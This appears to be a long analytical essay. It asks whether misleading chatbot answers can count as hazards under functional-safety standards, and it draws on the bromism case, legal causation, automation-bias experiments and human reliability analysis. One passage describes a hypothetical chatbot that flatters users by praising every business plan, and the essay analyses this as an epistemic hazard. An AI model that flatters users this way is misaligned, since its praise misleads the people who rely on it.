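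Coeckelbergh adapts an example about Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science does not support this. If an AI system then shows her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, she may be tempted to keep the old belief. The correlation may be accurate, and the effect can occur without anyone intending it. Claire is still free to change her mind, but the AI output has made that harder. A call for papers from the philosophy journal *Synthese*, circulated as ISPR's *Call* (2025), gives a broader definition that also includes being perceived as a knower by others, so it covers the disbelieved witness.

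A sceptic can reply that these wrongs matter only through their consequences. On this view, the officer's prejudice is serious because guilty people go free and witnesses learn to keep quiet as a result. Without such effects, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Someone who believes the wrong treaty date for life does not seem noticeably worse off.

Dunne and Kotsonis argue that consequences alone do not determine whether someone has been wronged. A trespasser who crosses a field, damages nothing and leaves unnoticed has wronged the owner without harming them. They apply the same distinction between wronging and harming to people as knowers. A patient who distrusts a doctor for being a white, heterosexual, middle-aged man wrongs the doctor, but the doctor's standing as a knower is unaffected because no widespread prejudice works against him.

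This argument supports the philosophical claim but weakens the case for covering case 3 in a safety standard. The standards are about harm, and a wrong without harm has no severity to rate. Such a wrong might still justify a legal duty on developers to make their systems truthful, a possibility Wachter and colleagues raise in their title.

Damage counts as harm only if it makes someone worse off. Bostrom gives the example of a dying mother whose son has been killed in a war. If the letter with the news arrives late, she dies in peace. On some theories of well-being, her life is still worse in one respect, because she was ignorant of something central to it. The sceptic could accept this and count knowledge as one of the consequences that matter. The disagreement would then be about which consequences matter, and safety engineers are unlikely to settle that.

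Lost skill is a firmer basis for case 3. If a pharmacist loses the ability to spot wrong doses, her patients are already less safe before anyone is poisoned, so even the sceptic has a reason to care. Whether a standard could manage such a loss is a separate question.

### The OECD's definition of an AI hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a much broader definition of hazard. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An incident involves at least one of four kinds of harm:

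- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Unlike ISO 26262, the OECD definition does not require a malfunction. An incident may also follow "directly or indirectly", so a person's intervening decision does not obviously rule one out. But the OECD defines a hazard as an event or circumstance, which is closer to what safety engineers call a hazardous event or hazardous situation.

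*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which set out these definitions, places psychological harm under health, financial loss under property, and misinformation under rights. Near misses count as hazards, and several small hazards can add up to a serious one. Cases 1 and 2 therefore fit the definitions well.

Case 3 fits only in part. Widespread false beliefs could count as harm to rights or communities, but a pharmacist's lost skill has no clear place unless it could plausibly lead to one of the listed harms. The OECD's monitor would probably miss the lost skill anyway, because it finds incidents and hazards by sorting news stories with language models, and a slow decline in skill rarely makes the news. The definitions are also a basis for reporting, not requirements that a product can fail, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which harms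 to address.

### A missing bridge, an invented citation and a flattering chatbot

Suppose a phone app misleads a driver with outdated data, routing them over a bridge that collapsed last month. If the car goes into the river, this is case 1. If the driver brakes in time but misses a flight because of the detour, this is case 2, and the near miss was still a hazard. Case 3 may also have played a part if the driver had stopped watching for barriers because the app had been right for years.

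An invented legal citation is usually case 2. A chatbot makes up a court decision, a lawyer cites it, and the client loses money or the case. If the lawyer looks the decision up first, no harm follows, although the citation was still an informational hazard. It is less clear when invented citations become case 3. Shao warns that AI-generated errors may get into the training data of later models, which could spread one fake decision widely. That would be a shared error, but lawyers could still correct it by looking the decision up. The damage to judgement would be much worse if so many fakes got into legal databases that looking a case up no longer showed whether it was real.

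The flattering chatbot is the hardest to classify. If it tells a user that a bad business plan is excellent and the user puts their savings into it, this is case 2. If it praises a user's decision to stop taking heart medication, this may be case 1.

But suppose the business plan is excellent. The praise and the user's belief are then both true, so there is no misleading output. But the chatbot would have praised a bad plan just as warmly, so its praise is no evidence that the plan is good. A user who hears such praise every day may come to rely on it and discount a friend who raises objections, which makes the chatbot an epistemic hazard. Checking this one answer would not reveal the problem, because it shows only when someone gives the same chatbot a bad plan and gets the same reply.

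## Can a person's decision be a link in the causal chain?

Bad advice from a chatbot injures nobody until a person acts on it. The argument for treating the advice as a hazard anyway has five premises:

1. The outcome is harm as the standards define it.
2. The definition of hazard does not exclude information as a source of harm.
3. An investigator can trace the chain from the output to a belief, an act and an injury.
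4. The human step in the chain is foreseeable.
5. Some measure can reduce the risk.

All five are open to objection. The most common objection is that someone who freely decides to follow advice is the real cause of what happens next, so their decision breaks the causal chain from the output to the injury. A poisoning that doctors reported in 2025 is a good test, because the injury is certain but nobody has produced the conversation with the chatbot.

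### The man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he was taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

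As he recovered, he explained what he had done. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that affects the mind, nerves and skin. It was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, about 230 times the upper limit of the reference range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

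In the vocabulary of hazard analysis, the case looks like this:

| Part of the chain | In this case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An answer that names bromide as a replacement for chloride without saying that it is poisonous to eat | Inferred from the man's account and a later test |
| Sequence of events | The man concludes that he can eat bromide | Inferred from what he did |
| | He buys sodium bromide online | His account |
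| Hazardous situation | He uses it in place of table salt for three months | His account, which fits the blood test |
| Harm | Bromism, with paranoia and hallucinations | Blood test and hospital observation |

The weakest link is between the chatbot and the man. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, and they write that they will never know for certain what output he received. Judging by the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This test makes the hazard plausible, but it was informal, and the people who ran it already knew what had happened.

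The man's own account is also ambiguous. According to the case report, the answer he read named bromide as a possible replacement for chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". Either ChatGPT mentioned cleaning or the doctors are guessing at what it meant. If ChatGPT mentioned it, the answer was much less misleading, and the man ignored what it said about the purpose of the replacement.

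### Harm and its source

Bromism is a poisoning, and the man also had acne, fatigue and slightly unsteady movements, so he suffered physical harm even if IEC 61508 leaves out mental illness. The definitions refer to injury to people and make no exception for people who injure themselves, so the harm counts even though he did it to himself. Someone could object that safety standards exist to protect people from equipment and not from their own experiments, but the designers of a press already have to plan for an operator who injures himself by reaching around the light curtain.

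Calling the answer a hazard is harder to defend. A suspended load can fall and bromide is toxic, but a sentence does nothing by itself. The strongest objection is that the definition would then cover everything that anybody might misunderstand, and a list that long would be useless to an engineer. If a sentence is a hazard because someone might act on it, then so are the nutrition course that gave the man the confidence to experiment and any chemistry textbook that describes bromide and chloride as similar.

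However, a hazard analysis always covers a particular product. A chatbot's developer would analyse the chatbot's answers, just as a press maker analyses the press, and neither would have to analyse the textbook. As with the painkiller overdose, an analyst could instead list bromide's toxicity as the hazard, as long as the sequence of events still includes the chatbot's answer, which somebody can do something about.

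This reply works for the plain definition of hazard in ISO/IEC Guide 51 and IEC 61508, but not for the definitions in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because those also specify what must cause the hazard.

### The objection from free choice

The idea that a decision can break a causal chain comes from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, legal inquiries into causation have two stages. Courts first test whether the act contributed to the outcome by asking what would have happened without it. They then consider whether there is a reason to limit responsibility for that contribution. One such reason is an intervening act (*novus actus interveniens*), a later event or another person's act that replaces the original act as the cause.

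English criminal law has a strict version of this rule. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords considered when someone who supplies an illegal drug is guilty of manslaughter if the buyer freely takes it and dies. It answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) reproduces the reasoning, including the legal scholar Glanville Williams's point that urging someone to do something does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

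On this view, ChatGPT at most gave the man an idea. He planned the experiment, ordered the chemical and ate it for three months, so the responsibility is his. In a column about the case, The Mining Journal's *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025), a urologist similarly argues that users have to ask their questions in the right context and keep a critical eye on the answers, which takes "knowledge and common sense". In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson likewise pointed to the company's terms, under which ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and users should not rely on its output as a sole source.

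The objection holds for many outputs. If a chatbot explains that sodium bromide is poisonous and the user eats it anyway, there is little reason to look for a cause beyond the user. But under the English rule, a person's act breaks the causal chain only if it is free, deliberate and *informed*. The man who experimented with bromide acted freely and deliberately, but he did not know what it would do to him. A misleading output is dangerous because it leaves the user uninformed. The House of Lords also listed deception and mistake among the exceptions to its general rule, along with youth, vulnerability and duress.

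Courts have had to decide how much a person can be unaware of and still make an informed choice. Benjamin Field gave whisky to Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old man who believed they were in a loving relationship. Farquhar died with the whisky and a prescribed sedative in his body, and a jury convicted Field of murder. An earlier appeal failed on the grounds that Farquhar did not know Field wanted him dead and so had not made an informed choice. In April 2026, the Court of Appeal disagreed and decided to quash the conviction, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that decision. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports the ruling that a supplier's secret intention for a drink to be fatal does not by itself make the decision to drink it legally uninformed.

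This helps the objector less than it first seems to. Field's murderous secret didn't make Farquhar's choice uninformed, but Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. The Court of Appeal added that if Field had secretly given him the sedative, the decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the hidden drug made the whisky much more dangerous. The judges also discussed a weak swimmer who enters the water because a companion has falsely promised to help if anything goes wrong. They thought Farquhar's case was different, because there was no evidence that he drank relying on any such promise.

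Whether a person's choice breaks the chain therefore seems to depend on whether they are wrong about the danger of the act. The man who ate bromide was wrong about the danger, so his choice would probably not break the chain even under this strict rule. No court has applied the rule to his case. Nobody would learn that bromide is poisonous from the general warning in OpenAI's terms, though an objector could still argue that anyone who reads the terms knows that the answers may be wrong.

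### Causation without blame

Courts are more willing in civil cases to trace an injury back to a false statement. In *Garcia v. Superior Court (State of California)* (1990), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of Grace Morales, whose former partner was on parole for murder and had threatened to kill her. According to her children's lawsuit, his parole officer knew about the threats but told her that the man was "not going to come looking" for her. He later kidnapped and shot her.

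The court allowed the children to rewrite their claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Under the rule it applied, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm if the listener reasonably relies on it, even if the information was free. The speaker has a duty of care if they know, or should realise, that someone's safety may depend on its accuracy. Another person's crime therefore did not automatically break the chain. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania has since called the same rule a "natural fit" for a claim that false information from the company Auto Max put a man at risk of physical injury.

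The children had also sued under a federal civil rights law, and they lost that part of the case. The Supreme Court of California held that, under that law, the former partner had caused the death, not the parole officer. The officer's statement could therefore be a cause of the death under one law but not the other, because the two laws assign responsibility for different reasons. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, describes this part of the inquiry as an evaluative judgement that often depends on common sense and policy.

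A hazard analysis doesn't require that judgement. It identifies what could lead to injury and estimates how likely that is and how bad the injury would be. An operator who reaches around a light curtain and loses a finger may be entirely to blame, but the engineer still includes that action in the analysis and moves the curtain. Glanville Williams accepted that urging you to do something may make it "very much more likely that you will do it". He didn't think this amounted to causing the act, but it is enough for a safety engineer to count the urging as a source of risk, because risk depends on the probability of harm and the urging has raised it.

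The difference also weakens an argument from EU law that seems to support the objector. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which never became law. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a person's assessment and subsequent act when the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission meant the directive to help injured people when an AI system makes it hard to show who was at fault, and it thought that in these cases one could simply trace the damage to a human act. That reason is about proof, and it does not imply that advice cannot contribute to an injury. The bromide case also suggests that the Commission was too optimistic, since it is easy to trace the poisoning to what the man ate but not to what ChatGPT told him.

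A better objection to separating causation from blame is that, in practice, a hazard analysis creates work for whoever makes the product, so listing the user's mistakes shifts some responsibility to the developer, whatever the analyst intends. That is true, but safety engineering treats other products the same way. A press maker has a duty to allow for careless operators, and this does not excuse the operators. Likewise, a developer could have a duty to reduce the danger of an answer while the user remains partly to blame for following it.

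### Foreseeing what people will do

Hardly anyone would have predicted that a man would season his food with sodium bromide for three months. One objection is that human behaviour is too varied for a hazard analysis, and that a developer who had to foresee every strange use of an answer would never finish. Engineers cannot test everyone who might read an answer in the way they can test how a brake wears.

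But the developer doesn't have to foresee this particular experiment, only that people will ask for food substitutes and that some of them will eat what the answer names. Functional safety already uses the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers types of behaviour rather than individual acts. OpenAI would also have little reason to tell users in its terms not to rely on its output alone if it did not expect some of them to do so. The level of risk depends partly on how often people act on wrong advice, which would have to be measured.

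The civil law on intervening acts uses similar ideas but applies them differently depending on who acts. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Key facts checklists*, which accompany a law textbook, the effect of an injured person's own act depends on how reasonable it was. If a third party acted, it can also matter whether the act was highly foreseeable. A court might well decide that eating an industrial chemical on a chatbot's suggestion was unreasonable and refuse compensation. An engineer would still want to know about the risk, because people can foreseeably act unreasonably.

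Much also depends on whether the user could have checked the answer. The man probably could have, since a search for the effects of eating sodium bromide would have turned up warnings, but he had no particular reason to look. The hospital that treated him also got a misleading output. Its laboratory equipment counted the bromide in his blood as chloride and reported far too much chloride, even though he had been avoiding it. The doctors grew suspicious because the reading did not fit his other results. They consulted poison specialists, and a separate test measured the bromide. The man had no other results to compare with ChatGPT's answer and, as far as the case report shows, nobody to ask.

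Some users have even less choice. A blind person who uses an app to read a medicine label aloud must trust the app, find someone to help or go without the medicine. A nurse with twenty patients cannot recalculate every risk score. Calling their reliance a free choice is technically correct but explains little about how an injury happened.

People sometimes don't check an AI system's answer even when they easily could. In June 2026, the UK Human Rights Blog described the case of a junior solicitor who asked an AI system what the insolvency rules said and got a rule that does not exist. The system had apparently warned that its answer might be inaccurate, but the false rule still ended up in the firm's dealings with the court. There is good reason to blame the solicitor, who had the training to check the answer and access to the legislation, but the case also gives developers good reason to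 assume that users will skip the check.

### What a traceable chain requires

The bromide case is itself the best objection to the claim that investigators can trace the chain. The harm is well documented, but the link to the chatbot rests on one patient's recollection, given while he was recovering from psychosis. If investigators cannot establish the link here, they are unlikely to do so when the injury is less distinctive.

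A hazard analysis comes before the accident. Engineers list brake failure as a danger before any car has crashed, and to do so they need a plausible path to harm, not proof that it has happened. After an accident, though, tracing the cause matters a great deal, because a developer who cannot tell which outputs have hurt people cannot correct the analysis. An investigator would need at least a log, a reference for what was true, and an account of what would have happened without the misleading output.

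An investigator would need a log of the whole conversation, including the date and the version of the model, not just the final answer. Eichenberger and colleagues point out that each ChatGPT reply is unique and builds on earlier inputs, so asking the same question again shows only what the system might have said. In the bromide case, a full log would show whether ChatGPT mentioned cleaning and whether the man had said he was asking about food. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that psychiatrists who study psychosis linked to chatbots also hope to learn from such logs. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 has rules on logging, but keeping conversations also means storing people's private questions.

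A log also cannot show what the user believed. In the *Garcia* case, the children's original claim was incomplete because they had not alleged that Morales believed the parole officer, and her known fear of her former partner suggested that she might not have. Evidence of belief has to come from what people do and say afterwards. The man's order for sodium bromide would be good evidence, especially if he placed it soon after the conversation.

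Without a reference for what was true, an investigator cannot say whether the answer was misleading. "Bromide can replace chloride" may be true in cleaning but is dangerously false in cooking. Whether a claim is accepted as true also depends on the date. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends the substance for epilepsy and says that it tastes very like common salt and can be eaten in its place with foods such as bread, butter or eggs. A model that had learned from old medical journals could repeat this advice accurately and still poison someone. The US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a European food safety review, describes skin disease and other ill effects in infants whose blood bromide levels were lower than this man's.

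When the fault is an omission, the investigator has to establish the facts and also decide what the answer should have included. Eichenberger and colleagues compare ChatGPT with a medical professional, who they presume would have asked why someone wanted to replace chloride. That comparison is reasonable for a health question, but less obviously fair if the man asked only about chemistry and never mentioned food.

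The counterfactual is what would have happened if ChatGPT's output had been different. The man had apparently already decided to give up chloride, so without ChatGPT he might have eaten unsalted food or found bromide some other way. The ordinary salt substitute, potassium chloride, was no use to him because it also contains chloride. The outcome also depends on how ChatGPT would have responded instead. If it had simply refused, he might have kept searching, but if it had warned him that bromide is poisonous, he would probably have stopped there.

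Researchers can give comparable groups of people answers with and without a warning and count how many in each group choose the dangerous option. This would show whether the warning makes a difference, which is what a developer needs to know. It would not prove what caused the poisoning that *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) places in Seattle, because nobody can observe what that man would have done with a different answer.

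### Whether anything would have helped

An output can be a hazard even if nobody knows how to make it safer, but a standard that identified a hazard and could require nothing in response would be of little use. The objection here is that OpenAI already warned users in its terms, and the insolvency lawyer went ahead despite an explicit warning. A chatbot that refused to discuss chemicals would also fail people with good reasons to ask.

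General warnings are weak, which is why safety engineers rank information for users last among their remedies. A specific warning in the answer is more promising, because it would have corrected the mistaken belief that led to the poisoning. It would have been better still to ask what the chloride substitute was for, which a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can do. OpenAI seems to accept that it can do more than rely on its terms. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the company said in 2025 that it was working to reduce the risks of using its services and to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice.

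It is more doubtful that such a question could count as a safety function. The brake on a rotating blade acts when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, but a person's intention to eat something cannot be measured this way. The chatbot would have to infer the intention from the conversation and might be wrong. A developer could still ask the chloride question in a thousand ways and count how often the reply offers bromide without a warning or a question about its purpose. The result would hold only for that version of the model and those wordings, but it would show whether a change had made the answers safer. Asking about the purpose would be a small inconvenience to other users, because someone who wanted the bromide for a hot tub would only have to say so.

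## How likely people are to act on a wrong output

To rate the hazard posed by a chatbot's answer, an engineer has to judge how probable the harm is, which requires estimating how often people act on wrong answers. The most direct way to estimate this is to deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

Psychologists studied this long before chatbots existed. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained over-reliance by how people divide their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated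 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The least experienced group rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

### Wrong advice to doctors

The closest test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

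Doctors given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. Doctors given flawed advice also scored 14 points lower on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning.

These figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the drop in those cases was about 37 points. Some doctors also never looked at the advice; NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

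*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often doctors give up a correct answer. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them to support its answer. The doctors judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

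In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these (35%). They did so in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A doctor who already leaned towards the wrong answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so the study can't show that the citations caused the switch. Still, it suggests that a single reliance figure for "doctors" would hide a lot of variation.

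Pathologists had the lowest overall rate in any of these studies. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, about a tenth, adopting the wrong prediction did strict harm to the diagnosis. One plausible reason is that pathologists have the tissue in front of them and are used to judging it for themselves, while a parent who asks a chatbot about a painkiller has nothing comparable to look at.

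### Wrong advice to everyone else

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, most participants could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes confidently gave the tempting one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

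That figure overstates how many mistakes the chatbot caused, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer on their own. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 31.5% right on the puzzles where it was wrong, a drop of about 14 points. An engineer estimating how many injuries a product adds needs that drop, because the share of people who followed wrong advice is at best an upper estimate.

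Shaw and Nave also tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half. Someone taking a medicine has much more at stake, but rarely learns immediately that the advice was bad.

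Explanations may not help much either. In an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients were heading for an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant patient data, but the notes had little influence, even when they didn't support the prediction.

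*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger single experiment on the public. It gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The experiment used no deliberately wrong advice.

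On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations, so users often left a correct suggestion out of their final answers. Conversations contained about two suggested conditions on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

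This study suggests that the public doesn't automatically follow chatbots' advice, and that failing to act on right advice may be as big a problem as acting on wrong advice. It can't show how often people act on wrong advice.

### How human reliability analysis assigns a number

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long had to estimate how often people make mistakes. In human reliability analysis, they assign each task a human error probability, which goes into the risk calculation alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. One widely used method is SPAR-H, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose guidance divides it into five steps.

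In SPAR-H, the analyst first decides whether the task is a diagnosis, an action or both. The starting error probability is 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. The analyst then rates conditions that make mistakes more or less likely, such as time, stress, training and display quality, and multiplies the starting probability by a number for each condition. A missing or misleading display has a multiplier of 50, which raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1% to 50%. A 50% error rate is well within the range of the AI experiments, although SPAR-H was designed for control rooms.

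The fourth step allows for dependence, which means that one mistake can make the next more likely. If a second operator would miss an error 10% of the time when working independently, but depends heavily on the first, SPAR-H adds 1 to 0.10 and halves the result, giving a probability of 55%. The last step sets a minimum probability so that multiplication can't produce an unrealistically small one.

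A newer method from the NRC, IDHEAS-ECA, breaks a task down further, into detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action and coordination between teams. The NRC bases its probabilities on simulator data, plant records, laboratory experiments, data from other industries and expert judgement, so even in a mature field some of them are educated guesses. Car makers use broad classes, rather than precise figures, to rate how well a driver could keep control.

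### Why reliance on AI is harder to estimate

Plant operators are trained, follow written procedures and use equipment that stays much the same for years, whereas chatbot users have no procedure and change their behaviour as they get used to the product.

People trust a system more as it gets better, so they may check it less. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The sample is tiny, but if the effect is real, vigilance fades after just one correct task.

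Greater accuracy might therefore improve safety less than a developer expects. If wrong answers fall from 1% to 0.5% while the share of them that people act on rises from 30% to 60%, the number of injuries stays the same. The lung pathology trial is evidence against assuming that people will act on most of an accurate AI's errors, though, because the AI was wrong only about 2% of the time and the pathologists still resisted most of its errors.

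Many users can also receive the same wrong answer. A plant operator who misreads a gauge makes one mistake at one plant, but a model that has learned a wrong dose may repeat it to thousands of people. This doesn't change the average number of injuries, but it can concentrate them in fewer years. An average of 0.3 injuries a year could mean 30 injuries in one year of each century and none in the others. But similar questions don't always produce the same error. Two participants in the study by Bean and colleagues described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An investigator who finds one wrong answer therefore can't tell how many other users received it.

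Finally, the model may change after the test. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models had overtaken all three they tested by the time the study came out in February 2026. The study's figures for how often the models were right are therefore of little use for a current product. Experiments with planted errors should stay useful for longer, because they measure how people respond to a wrong answer whichever model wrote it. However, if a newer model is more persuasive, people could act on its wrong answers more often than the results suggest.

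A hospital may not be able to keep using the model version it tested. Chanda and colleagues chose a model with openly available weights partly because services that offer only remote access don't let a clinic stay on one version.

### A worked calculation

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about medicines a year. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- 1% of the answers are wrong
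- staff act on 30% of the wrong answers
- other checks, such as a pharmacist's review, miss 10% of the resulting mistakes
- 10% of the mistakes that get through injure a patient

The probability of an injury in one consultation is then:

0.01 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00003

That is 3 injuries in 100,000 consultations, or 0.3 a year. If the hospital will accept no more than one injury in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year, it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 300. It might add a program that compares every dose with a reference table and blocks the wrong ones. The program would have to miss no more than 1 in 300 wrong doses, a failure probability of about 0.0033, which is in the SIL 2 band.

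Strictly, that band is for functions that rarely have to act, and this program would have to handle about 100 wrong answers a year. But the hourly scale also gives SIL 2 if every dangerous failure counts as an injury, because one injury in 1,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

With the other numbers fixed, the number of injuries per year happens to equal the share of wrong answers that staff act on, so it is easy to try out the rates from the experiments.

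| Whose reliance rate | Acted on | Injuries a year | Reduction needed | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who saw no supporting citation (Chanda and colleagues) | 8% | 0.08 | 80 | SIL 1 |
| Pathologists in the lung trial | 10% | 0.10 | 100 | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| Illustrative figure | 30% | 0.30 | 300 | SIL 2 |
| All doctors in the citation study | 35% | 0.35 | 350 | SIL 2 |
| Puzzle solvers with rewards and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 58% | 0.58 | 580 | SIL 2 |
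| Doctors who saw a supporting citation | 65% | 0.65 | 650 | SIL 2 |
| Puzzle solvers in the first experiment | 80% | 0.80 | 800 | SIL 2 |

The reliance rate varies tenfold, but the result moves by only one level. Even if staff acted on every wrong answer, there would be one injury a year and the hospital would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, which is the upper limit of SIL 2. SIL bands are so wide that a rough estimate is often enough, so not knowing exactly how people will behave is a weak reason to say that nobody can rate this hazard.

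But the rates in the table don't all measure the same thing. The doctors in the citation study had already committed to an answer, which probably made it easier to resist a wrong one, whereas the puzzle solvers could open the chatbot before answering. A nurse who doesn't know the right dose seems closer to the puzzle solvers, so I expect the higher rates to apply.

### Where the multiplication fails

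Multiplying the averages assumes that the steps are independent, but a wrong answer that fools the user is also more likely to fool the next person. Suppose half of the chatbot's wrong answers are obvious, so staff act on 10% of them and the pharmacist misses 2% of the resulting mistakes. The other half are convincing, so staff act on 50% and the pharmacist misses 18%. The two halves still average 30% and 10%, but there are 0.46 injuries a year instead of the 0.3 calculated from the averages.

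AI errors may also be concentrated where people are least able to catch them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and when people saw its output on these questions, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

The figure for other checks is even more doubtful. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's reasoning before reviewing the dose is not an independent check. If the dependence is high by the SPAR-H definition, the pharmacist misses 55% of the mistakes instead of 10%. That gives 1.65 injuries a year and a required risk reduction factor of 1,650, which is SIL 3. This change affects the result more than the entire range of reliance rates in the table.

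Even an independent checker may do badly when mistakes are rare. In an experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed 51.1% of targets when only one case in ten was a target. Combining several people's judgements made this worse, because the typical person was already missing more than half. Mistakes are even rarer in the hospital example, where only one answer in a hundred is wrong. Most of the reliance experiments planted errors in a third to a half of the cases, which limits what they show about rare errors. Users who meet an error once in a hundred answers may be less alert than the participants were.

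The 1% figure also depends on users. The models in the Oxford study named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given complete descriptions of the scenarios, but around 70% of the time in conversations with users, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. A model's error rate in use could therefore be several times its error rate on a benchmark.

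The calculation also leaves out the injuries that the chatbot prevents, because functional safety's definition of risk doesn't include benefits. CORA helped doctors correct 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong. Functional safety would rate only the 23. A hospital that switched CORA off would remove the hazard but probably end up with more misdiagnoses.

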